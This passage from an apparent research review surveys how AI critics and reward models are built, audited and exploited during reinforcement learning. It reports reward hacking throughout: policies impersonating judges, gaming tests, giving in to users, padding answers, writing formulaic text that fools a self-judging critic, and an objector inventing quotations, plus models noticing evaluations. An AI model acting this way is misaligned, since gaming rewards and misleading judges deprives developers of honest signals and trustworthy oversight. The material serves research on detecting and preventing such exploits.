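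Independence may not explain all of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the critic that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the critic that only scored answers had 256. Giving both critics the same token limit would separate the effect of committing to an answer first from the effect of reasoning longer.

In three training runs with Qwen3-4B that used the answer-first verdict as the reward, the verdict accepted no wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

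The setup also favoured the remedy by suppressing only the policy's reasoning, so the same model got about 20% of problems right as the policy and 93% as the critic. A developer with such a critic could train the policy on the critic's answers instead of its verdicts. On harder tasks, a critic that must solve the problem first loses the main advantage of critique, that checking can be easier than solving. It also accepts a correct answer only when it reaches that answer itself, so a critic that solves 30% of the problems would reject most of the policy's correct answers.

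### When the critic's own answer is wrong

In Zhou's programming test, the remedy's effect depended on the critic's ability. When an 8-billion-parameter critic committed to its own solution before picking from 16 programs, the gap fell from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for each task over 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring programs from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from the critic, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

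One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. They merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and Opus cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When Opus had to commit to its own program first, no bad program scored well in either run.

On a task about parsing durations, the same change increased the number of bad programs with high scores, from 37 to 50 in one pair of runs and from 41 to 75 in the other. Opus's own program accepted malformed durations, so programs with the same fault now matched it.

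Gozel proposes a quick check before using this remedy, in which the critic solves a few tasks and its solutions are run against hidden tests. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted that the remedy would have trouble there. Opus solved the range task only once in three attempts, and each run relied on a single committed program, so the remedy's success on that task may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time. When it served as the critic without committing first, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. A critic's ability on the particular task can therefore matter more than its general strength.

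Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and the experiment covered only four small tasks. The paper's broader survey of existing software examined 24 relevant default critic set-ups in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None made the critic commit first, and nine told it to reason step by step with the answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

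### Panels that solve instead of score

Panels work better when their members answer the question independently. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Choosing the model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, and choosing by the model's own scores was right on 30.0%. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of models from four companies was right on 56.7%. No way of choosing among the 12 solutions could have done better, because none of them was right on the remaining problems.

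These models' errors were at least as correlated as those of Kohli's critics, with an average correlation of 0.47 across families. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. When critics can only accept or reject an answer, all the critics that misjudge it cast the same vote. If models instead solve a problem with many possible answers, those that fail can give different wrong answers, so the right answer can win with only a few votes.

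Liu measured how often a panel's protection fails because all its models agree on the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 3% of difficult science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. On the science questions, a unanimous panel was right only 77% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes occurred because every model applied a textbook convention where it didn't belong.

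Agreement can also provide a training signal. Fine-tuning small models on answers that the panel agreed with produced most of the gain that correct labels would have given. A panel is less useful when one member is much stronger than the rest, because voting then does no better than that member alone.

### Essays, plans and long agent runs

Committing first is hardest when a task has many good answers. In the bill example, a critic could write its own function and compare its charges with the agent's on thousands of random bills. But if the critic's function gives the leftover cent to the first diner and the agent's gives it to the last, requiring an exact match would reject correct code. The critic would do better to commit to properties that any correct answer must have, such as charges that add up to the bill and differ from each other by at most one cent.

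An essay has few such properties, but a critic can at least set its standards before reading the essay. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline method in which the critic sees only the request, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how it might fail, and writes four to seven questions for judging the responses. This stops the critic from choosing standards to suit a particular essay, but a plausible passage can still mislead it about whether the essay meets them. The independence bound gives no protection, because there is no answer to match.

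A critic may still be able to check parts of an essay or a plan by comparing them with its own answers. If an essay gives the date of a treaty, the critic can answer "When did the parties sign the treaty?" before seeing the essay's date. If a building plan lists prices, the critic can add them up before seeing the plan's total. It must still use judgement to decide whether the essay's argument is persuasive or the building is worth having.

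A critic can't redo the hundreds of steps in a long agent run, but it can reproduce a few selected results. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives reasons this can work even when the critic and policy are the same model. Comparing several runs of the same task reveals where they disagree, and the critic can then look up a source or repeat a calculation to settle the point. The policy had the same tools but may not have detected that the point was in doubt. Comparison can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, so *VeriHarness* also uses a separate context to challenge claims that all the runs share.

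### Rewarding a critic for objecting

A critic that can't solve the task may still judge well if another model points out the flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve problems and to argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the objection and voted eight times. The solver earned the share of votes for the solution, r, and the objector earned 1 − r, so the two roles couldn't both gain from a lenient verdict even though they shared weights.

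When the judge saw only the solution, its verdicts became less accurate as training went on, and the policy's own accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. With the objector, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy kept most of its gains. The policy's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the objector, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key, so the objector closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. In early trials, frozen objectors did no better than none, which suggests that the objector has to learn along with the policy.

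The objector could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues capped its objections at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the objector invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The weakened judge was more accurate when the solver could reply. The judge in these experiments only had to decide whether a final answer was right, and false objections to an essay or a plan might be much harder for it to detect.

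## Why is a critic's reliability hard to audit at scale?

Developers need to know how often any critic they use accepts wrong work. They usually measure this by labelling a sample of outputs as right or wrong and comparing the labels with the critic's verdicts. This is easy if a program can supply the labels, but then the developer has less need of a critic. On most tasks that call for a critic, people have to label the outputs, and they need more labels as the policy improves.

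### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a critic accepts 1% of wrong outputs, and a developer wants to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. Only wrong outputs count, because the false-positive rate is a share of wrong outputs. With n of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

Setting the rate to 0.01 and the margin to 0.005 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,521

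The developer therefore needs about 1,500 outputs known to be wrong, of which the critic will accept about 15. Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so the developer has to label many more to find them. If one output in ten is wrong, finding 1,500 requires labelling about 15,000. If the policy improves until only one in a hundred is wrong, it requires labelling about 150,000.

Labelling only the outputs that the critic accepts hardly helps. If the policy fails one time in ten and the critic accepts every right output, only about one accepted output in 900 is wrong. Measuring that share to within half its value takes almost 14,000 labels.

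A less ambitious audit takes less work. If the critic rejects all of 300 wrong outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%, because a critic with a 1% rate would reject all 300 only about 5% of the time. But even a good critic, with a rate of 0.1%, has about a one-in-four chance of failing this test.

The labels have to be much more accurate than the critic, because labelling mistakes can greatly inflate a rate this low. Of the 15,000 outputs, 13,500 are right. If the labellers mark 1% of those as wrong, they add 135 outputs to the 1,500 that really are wrong, and a good critic accepts nearly all of the 135. The critic then seems to have accepted 150 of 1,635 wrong outputs, or 9%, when its true rate is 1%.

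### What human reviewers miss

OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT showed how far human labels could fall short of that standard. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated flawless. Whenever the critic reported a problem, they asked a person to recheck the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

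The comparison is imperfect. The critic chose which answers went into the first group, so those answers probably had more faults to begin with. It also sometimes invented bugs, and its critiques may have convinced some reviewers that these were real. But even at 6%, a single reviewer's "flawless" rating is too unreliable to measure an error rate of 1%.

Careful review was also slow. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer. At that speed, reviewing 15,000 outputs would take one person 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Even at that pace, the contractors caught many fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. Labelling an output right or wrong takes less time than writing a critique, but a hurried reviewer is likely to miss more.

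McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The contractors did worse on harder problems, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer bugs than the critic did by itself. The critic is therefore a useful assistant for most labelling, but its help is a problem when the critic itself is being audited, because labels it has influenced will tend to agree with it.

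Later evidence suggests that it is still hard to get annotators to agree. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing examples and removed those on which they disagreed, which left 207. Removing the disputed examples makes the labels more trustworthy, but the test then covers only clear cases, and a critic may do worse on the 41% that were removed. People may disagree less about code, since creative writing is partly a matter of taste.

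### Tests on old or borrowed outputs

Even a test with perfect labels measures a critic's reliability only on the kind of output the test includes. Planted bugs are convenient because the developer knows where they are, but they differ from the errors models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than the bugs reviewers had caught in real answers. A version of CriticGPT trained largely on planted bugs learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A test built from similar bugs would barely reveal this weakness because it would contain few errors of those types.

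Testing a critic on other models' outputs can also be misleading. A critic that judges another model's patches almost perfectly can be more lenient towards a patch it has just written in the same conversation. A judge's agreement with the labels may also drop from 80% on one set of tests to 51.9% on a wider one.

Old outputs from the same policy become less representative as it trains. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) followed policies that could raise a frozen reward model's score by giving in to users who disagreed with a correct answer, writing at length, or gaming a program's tests. The share of outputs that combined a high score with signs of exploitation grew during training, reaching 26% for giving in, 40% for length and 42% for gaming tests. A sample from the start of training would have contained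 far fewer such outputs.

The developer can keep testing the critic on fresh outputs, but each test needs new labels. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for exploitation every 25 steps. Over 450 steps, that schedule would require 18 audits, or 270,000 labels at 15,000 per audit. Using a panel of models, as they did, avoids the human labelling but doesn't show how often the panel is wrong.

Test results also reflect a critic's usual reliability only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, but this doesn't establish that models recognise when they are being tested as critics.

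### When a better policy spoils the audit

Auditing a critic on fresh outputs can also mislead. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied critics that check one of a task's several conditions, as when a critic scores a single rubric item.

Suppose the bill function succeeds only if it charges whole cents and the charges add up to the bill. One critic checks only for whole cents. The developer has labels only for whether the whole task passed or failed, and so measures how well the critic's scores separate successful attempts from failed ones.

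Some failed attempts charge fractions of a cent, and a good critic scores them below the successes. Other failed attempts charge whole cents that don't add up. The critic should score these as highly as the successes, because they meet the only condition it checks. If q is the share of failed attempts that already meet the critic's condition, then

AUC in the audit = (1 − q) × own AUC + q × cross AUC

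The own AUC measures how well the critic separates successes from attempts that break its condition. The cross AUC measures how well it separates successes from attempts that meet its condition but fail for another reason. A perfect whole-cents critic has an own AUC of 1. Its cross AUC is 0.5, because it gives both groups the same score and AUC counts a tie as half. In the audit it therefore gets

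(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

Suppose that early in training, 84 of every 100 failed attempts charge fractions of a cent. Then q is 0.16, and the perfect critic has an AUC of 0.92. Later, when the policy has learned to charge whole cents, 96 of every 100 failures are wrong totals. This raises q to 0.96 and lowers the same critic's AUC to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Cieślak and Łubiński call this *on-policy audit collapse*.

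These two values of q come from an experiment on school mathematics, where an answer had to be correct and also appear in a box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the share of full successes from 30% to 65%. The AUC of a learned box-format critic for predicting full success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although its AUC for detecting the box was above 0.99 both before and after training.

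Knowing q isn't enough to correct the result. When q was 0.16, the audit's AUC of 0.92 implied an own AUC of at least 0.90. When q was 0.96, attempts that broke the format had so little weight that the audit's AUC of 0.51 was compatible with any own AUC from 0 (every pair ordered backwards) to 1 (every pair ordered correctly).

A developer can't dismiss a falling AUC as an artefact either. In an engine-design task, Cieślak and Łubiński also let a generator exploit a critic without limits. The critic gave the generator's designs a 99.99% chance of being feasible, when only 1.8% were. AUC falls in the audit whether the critic is sound or the policy is exploiting it.

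### When the worse critic gets the better result

An audit of this kind can also rank two critics in the wrong order. Suppose critic A checks for whole cents perfectly, so its own AUC is 1 and its cross AUC is 0.5. Critic B makes some mistakes about whole cents, with an own AUC of 0.9, but its score also reflects hints about whether the total is right, which gives it a cross AUC of 0.6. When q is 0.16, A gets 0.92 in the audit and B gets 0.85. When q is 0.96, A gets 0.52 and B gets 0.61. The order switches at

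q\* = A's lead in own AUC ÷ (A's lead in own AUC + B's lead in cross AUC)

which is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.5, in this example.

Cieślak and Łubiński prove that a critic that predicts success on the whole task achieves the best possible AUC. A developer who keeps choosing the critic with the highest AUC will therefore tend to replace a check on whole cents with another judgement of the whole function. That critic can't show which condition failed, and the cues it relies on may not predict success for code from another policy.

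The formula correctly predicted when the audit would score an imperfect critic above a perfect one in the experiments. In the engine-design task, it predicted that the order would switch at a q of 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, and the audit gave the imperfect feasibility critic a higher score (0.532) than the perfect one (0.515). In the mathematics experiment, the format critic's score gave no useful information about whether the answer was correct, so the perfect critic still scored higher.

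They found a larger reversal in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with the emotions they express. A text counted as a success if it expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude, and 52% of the failures expressed gratitude but no annoyance. A critic trained to recognise annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 at that task but only 0.44 in the audit. Adding a gratitude score to the critic lowered its AUC for annoyance to 0.57 and raised its audit AUC to 0.68. Giving gratitude still more weight raised the audit AUC to 0.73, but made the critic slightly worse than guessing at recognising annoyance. Cieślak and Łubiński picked this pair of emotions after the fact as a clear case, so the result shows that reversals occur in ordinary text but not how common they are.

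### Retraining on a false alarm

A developer who sees a critic's AUC fall may retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, which can damage a critic that was working properly. If the labels record success on the whole task, training pushes the critic towards predicting that success instead of the condition it is meant to check. Labels for that condition avoid this problem, but the latest outputs may contain hardly any violations for the critic to learn from.

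Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on policies that designed signal-processing programs for heart recordings (ECGs). The critic checked whether each program was valid and within its limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. Before retraining, it made no errors on the original policies' designs. After training, the policies had learned the limits so well that, with Llama as the policy, none of the usable groups of designs contained a violation.

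The researchers retrained the critic in three ways, then used it to screen 16 designs and choose the best. The table shows results for Llama and a critic built from decision trees. The AUC columns measure the critic on its own condition, and the last column shows how often the chosen design broke the limits.

| Data for retraining | AUC, original policy's designs | AUC, another model's designs | Chosen designs over the limits |
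|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |
| Latest designs, labels for overall success | 0.57 | 0.49 | 20.6% |
| Latest designs, labels for the limits | 0.77 | 0.78 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus designs from the original policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |

A rate of about 15% in the last column was unavoidable because some groups contained no design within the limits. Retraining on overall success made the critic worse in all four combinations of policy and critic type. Retraining on correct labels without older designs did serious damage only in the combination shown here, so in most cases the kind of label mattered more than the missing failures. Adding the older designs prevented the damage every time.

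A rule that retrained the critic on overall success whenever its AUC in the audit fell by 0.05 would have triggered in all four combinations, although every critic was perfect on its own condition. Retraining also didn't reliably raise the AUC in the audit. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a rise of at least 0.05 for both types of critic with Phi, the other policy, but the AUC rose by 0.04 for one type and fell by 0.01 for the other. A developer following the rule could therefore trigger it again after retraining.

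GoEmotions shows that the content of the extra data matters more than its amount. Trained on correct labels but only eight annoyed texts, the annoyance critic had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random texts raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed texts instead raised it to 0.606.

### Keeping a critic's own failures in the test

The developer can fix this by labelling whether each output meets the critic's own condition, and by including enough outputs that break it in both the test and any retraining data. Finding those outputs among the policy's latest work can take a lot of labelling. If q is 0.96, only four in 100 failed attempts break the condition, so collecting 1,500 of them means labelling 37,500 failures. If one attempt in ten fails, the developer has to go through 375,000 attempts to find that many failures. If the policy has stopped breaking the condition altogether, labelling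 more of its latest work won't turn up any of the outputs needed.

Stored failures from earlier versions of the policy are much cheaper. A developer can add them to the test directly, or use them to make two test sets with different known values of q. Each set gives one equation with the same two unknowns, the own AUC and the cross AUC. With q at 0.2 and 0.8, for example,

own AUC = (0.8 × AUC of first set − 0.2 × AUC of second set) ÷ 0.6

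If each measured AUC is within 0.01 of the truth, the answer is within about 0.017, however well the current policy meets the condition.

The two sets must draw on the same pool of failures and differ only in the proportions. Outputs from two stages of training are unsuitable because the failures may have changed between stages. In one case where they had, the own AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.821, and a forecast based on the older outputs was off by 0.10 from the measured AUC. Stored failures have the same weakness, because they can't show how the critic will handle a kind of violation that no earlier policy produced.

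Audit collapse doesn't arise if the developer has reliable labels for each condition and tests each critic against the labels for its own condition, with enough failures of each kind. It also doesn't arise if the critic is supposed to judge success on the whole task, and the effect is small as long as most failures still break the critic's condition. Cieślak and Łubiński point out that current training with rubrics has everything needed for audit collapse, but they don't claim that any developer runs this exact cycle of audit and retraining. They also didn't retrain a critic as large as a language model, or continue training a policy with a damaged critic. The formula for the audit's AUC holds exactly for critics of any size, but the harm from retraining still needs testing on larger ones.

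### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can also pass an audit of its verdicts while relying on features that a policy could easily fake. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the same choice. But o3 compared the lengths and identified the missing name, while o3-mini credited the emoji and a heading labelling the advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy trained against o3-mini could earn the same credit by adding the heading to advertisements of any length.

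Wang and colleagues measured this difference across 19 models. They used GPT-5 to break experts' written explanations into separate points, usually keeping examples with three to seven. Each model chose between two responses and listed its main reasons, and another model matched those reasons to the experts' points, using each reason only once. The measure is

rationale consistency = average share of the experts' points that the model also gives

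The best models reached only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons are false, because a valid reason that the experts didn't mention adds nothing to the score, and a model limited to five reasons can't match all of seven expert points. Close agreement between the scores from two matching models shows that the measure is stable, but not that it identifies bad reasoning correctly. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually implies intent to deceive, but their test shows only a mismatch between verdicts and reasons.

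*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al.) found that critics choosing between two answers often reached the right verdict with a flawed critique. They rarely gave a sound critique with a wrong verdict. Right answers with flawed reasoning were very rare when models solved mathematics problems, because invalid reasoning seldom leads to the one right answer.

Training a critic on its verdicts alone can make its reasons match experts' reasons less closely, as it did in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons raised this match, called rationale consistency, from 25% to 37%. On JudgeBench, which tests verdicts, the resulting critic scored 82.0%, seven points higher than one trained on verdicts alone. But the method needs written explanations from experts, which cost more than right-or-wrong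 labels.

### Searching for a critic's errors

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare errors, so some researchers search for them deliberately. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's scores to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that writes good responses. At each position, it takes the five most likely next tokens and selects one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response that the reward model scores poorly.

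REFORM looks for bad responses with good scores, which are the errors a policy in training would exploit. It starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers its responses towards higher scores. In one example, the reward model gave 2.8 to an answer that explained how to steal personal data and 6.0 to a variant full of misspellings.

Pathmanathan and Huang added such failures to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. On average, the retrained model held up better when they padded responses or added repetitions and misspellings, but slightly worse when they changed capitalisation. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs from one dataset fell only from 68.8% to 67.0%. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

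REFORM's search for bad responses with high scores was less complete than its search for good responses with low scores. It found more of these bad responses when it considered ten or more tokens at each position, but the text became less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that no search through text is likely to produce every possible failure, and they don't claim that the repaired reward model is robust in general.

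Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, keeps the search going as the detector improves. It trains two models against each other. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The Hacker earns less when the Auditor recognises an exploit, which pushes it to find others. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to reduce the reward in ordinary training:

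reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ set to 2, an estimate of 0.9 preserves 81% of the score, and an estimate of 0.2 preserves 4%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the share of programs that gamed their tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. Training with the Auditor raised it to only 18.4%, and the success rate on hidden tests was slightly higher than with ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, a one-time repair like REFORM's, left the share at 32.3%.

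The Auditor's accuracy depends on the test set, just as a critic's does. On one set of high-scoring responses, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of each class. In other tests, its average AUC was 0.82, which is lower than those error rates would allow on the same responses. Its accuracy also depends on the exploit. An Auditor trained on exploits that involved gaming tests had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62 on exploits that didn't. The method also requires a frozen reward model whose internals the developer can read, so it doesn't fit a critic that changes with the policy or one that runs behind another company's interface.

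If the response is labelled correctly, an error that either search finds is real, and the developer can fix it. But neither search can establish a false-positive rate, because both target errors, and the share of their outputs that fool the critic doesn't show how often the policy's outputs will. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak or aimed at the wrong kind of exploit. Both teams tested reward models that output a single number, not critics that write out their reasons.

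In ordinary training, the reward also rises when the frozen Auditor misclassifies an exploit as a genuine response, so the policy can learn to exploit the Auditor's errors as well as the reward model's. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand such training because the Hacker was trained much harder to evade it, but checking whether it does requires new outputs and new labels from a source that neither the policy nor the Auditor influences.

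## How much outside evidence does the loop need?

Labels from outside the loop are expensive, so developers try to use as few as they can. Some loops check every output against an outside anchor, such as test results, an answer key or human labels. Loops that appear to work without an anchor often have a less obvious one.

### Self-made criteria and self-assigned rewards

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to write criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate, frozen model decided whether each attempt met each criterion. In one run of the method, which is called RLCER, the trained model's solutions earned reward only for meeting the criteria, not for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions still rose. With random rewards,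 accuracy didn't improve and dropped suddenly around step 200.

But the answer key still influenced the reward, because a criterion counts only if

correlation (criterion met, final answer correct) > 0.2

across several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts are right. A criterion that three right attempts and one wrong attempt meet has a correlation of 0.5, so it counts. If two of each meet it, the correlation is 0 and it doesn't. A meaningless criterion that four attempts meet by chance has a 24% chance of counting, and when it does, it favours the right attempts in that group. The filter therefore leaks part of the answer key into the reward, whatever the criteria say. The random rewards didn't go through this filter, so the comparison can't show how much the content of the criteria contributed. Random criteria put through the same filter would be a better control.

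RLCER also can't help when every attempt fails, because the correlation is then undefined and no criterion counts.

When Sheng and colleagues added the criteria to an ordinary outcome reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.8% with the outcome reward alone. On AIME 2025, the scores were 33.3% and 32.5%, respectively. They capped every run at 1,500 steps and haven't tested the method on tasks without checkable answers.

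In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown puzzles without using an answer key in the reward. Instead, a frozen copy of the model judged the answers. It saw only the final answer, so the policy's arguments couldn't influence its judgement. Performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked the answers.

That result depended on how Simonds and colleagues worded the critic's instructions. They tried four prompts, and under the three less explicit ones the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the critic accepted. They could detect this and rewrite the prompt because a program can check Countdown answers. The successful training run didn't use this outside check, but the researchers had used it to design the run.

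They then had the model generate practice problems for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition whose qualifying exam has 20 questions. After training on its own verdicts, the model scored 43% on the exam, which they report as an 8% improvement. Its score then levelled off, and they suspect the frozen critic limited further gains. On a simpler set of integrals, the critic's false-positive rate was about 10% and rose slowly during training. With GPT-4o as the critic, a stronger policy's score rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped training to save money.

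Both tasks suit self-judging unusually well. Checking a Countdown answer takes a little arithmetic, and checking an integral only requires differentiating it.

### What happens when training continues

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K and had it judge its own answers. The same weights, updated throughout training, served both roles. The critic's prompt ended with "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "yes". In the early results, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key. Those results alone would have suggested that the key was unnecessary.

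When the researchers kept training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some stated the final answer repeatedly, and others included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a set of labelled problems, which is itself outside evidence.

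Giving the critic a few known answers also prevented it. For some training prompts, the researchers put the correct answer into the critic's prompt, just before the question. The reward was still the probability of "yes", but the critic only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts. It fell slightly with 1%, which is about one prompt in each 96-prompt update.

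### Why one prompt in a hundred might be enough

It is surprising that so few known answers made a difference, because the policy would seem to do better by using a stock phrase that fools the critic on 99 prompts and fails on one. The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the critic's judgements of correctness. Soft-SVeRL did this directly by training the critic on labelled examples, but in RLME the known answers only change the rewards for the policy's solutions.

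The way RLME calculates advantages offers another explanation:

advantage = log p(yes) − group mean of log p(yes)

Unlike standard GRPO, RLME doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose three of six attempts are right and the critic has the answer. It might put the probability of "yes" at 0.99 for the right attempts and 0.01 for the wrong ones, which gives advantages of about +2.3 and −2.3. Without the answer, a critic that the policy has learned to fool might give three attempts 0.99 and the other three 0.90, which gives advantages of only about +0.05 and −0.05. One group with a known answer would carry as much weight as 48 groups without one.

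If the researchers had divided by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been +1 and −1 in both groups, and the known answers would have supplied only 1% of the signal. So the 1% result may not hold for ordinary GRPO. Repeating the experiment with the division restored would show whether it does. The result also comes from easy problems, where knowing the answer makes the critic's job trivial. A critic of essays would gain much less from seeing one good essay.

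### Using checkable tasks to train the critic

Moonshot AI used outside evidence differently when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. A program could check the results of some training tasks, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. For tasks such as creative writing, the model compared its own answers in pairs, guided by rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

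Moonshot first used preference data to train the model as a critic. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts at tasks whose answers could be checked. Like the calibration reward in MISE, this ties the critic's judgments to real results. It also trains the critic on the policy's current mistakes, but only in subjects such as mathematics and code. The critic gets better at judging stories only if what it learns from those subjects carries over.

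Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, used an answer key for every training question and added self-critique to it. Their model answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. For each question it makes eight attempts, and a critic, which is an earlier copy of the model, compares them in pairs:

reward = 1 if the answer is right + 1 if the format is valid + share of comparisons won

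A tie counts as half a win. The last term can't exceed 1, so among attempts in the correct format, a wrong answer can at best match the score of a right one. When some attempts are right, the critic mostly decides which of them has the better reasoning. But if all eight are wrong, only the critic's preferences separate them.

Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the critic if the policy's accuracy on a batch of training questions hasn't fallen. On MMAU test-mini, an audio test of 1,000 questions, the model scored 76.1%, compared with 74.6% when trained with the answer key alone and 75.1% with a frozen outside judge. Replacing the critic every 50 steps eliminated the whole gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the difference between self-critique and the answer key alone is 15 questions. Fan and colleagues compared the replacement schedules on the same test, so the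 score for the one they chose may be inflated. In a blind check of only four cases, three people agreed with the critic's verdicts.

### Testing only the doubtful cases

When each check takes a lot of time or computation, a developer can save checks for the outputs the critic is unsure about. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verify Less, Evolve More* with agents that propose improvements to machine-learning programs, where checking an idea means training and testing a model. The researchers collected about 28,000 ideas with known results and used most of them to train critics to predict whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference. The larger critic was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training.

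They then froze the critics and trained policies to propose better ideas. A critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the researchers tested the idea. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller policy's average score rose to 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea was tested. The larger policy's rose to 24.6, compared with 19.3.

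At that budget, many imperfect rewards were better than fewer accurate ones. But the budget doesn't count the 28,000 test results used to build the critics, almost three times as many as each policy received. The method saves tests overall only if developers reuse the critic enough.

The critic can also be confidently wrong. On the researchers' benchmark, testing the 30% of ideas the critic was least sure about caught about 70% of its errors, and a policy could learn to exploit the errors that remained. In a run with no tests, the policy generally kept improving for up to 160 steps on two selected tasks. RLME also improved at first, so these gains don't rule out a later collapse.

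| Loop | Where outside evidence enters | Training outputs it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonds and colleagues | Choice of the critic's prompt | None | Improved, then levelled off on the calculus exam |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, no answers | Nowhere in the reward | None | Accuracy collapsed after long training |
| The same, with some answers | Critic's prompt | 1% or 10% of prompts | Slight decline with 1%, stable with 10% |
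| Bai and colleagues | Critic's training, then tests of doubtful ideas | 36.3% of ideas | Better than testing every idea on the same budget |
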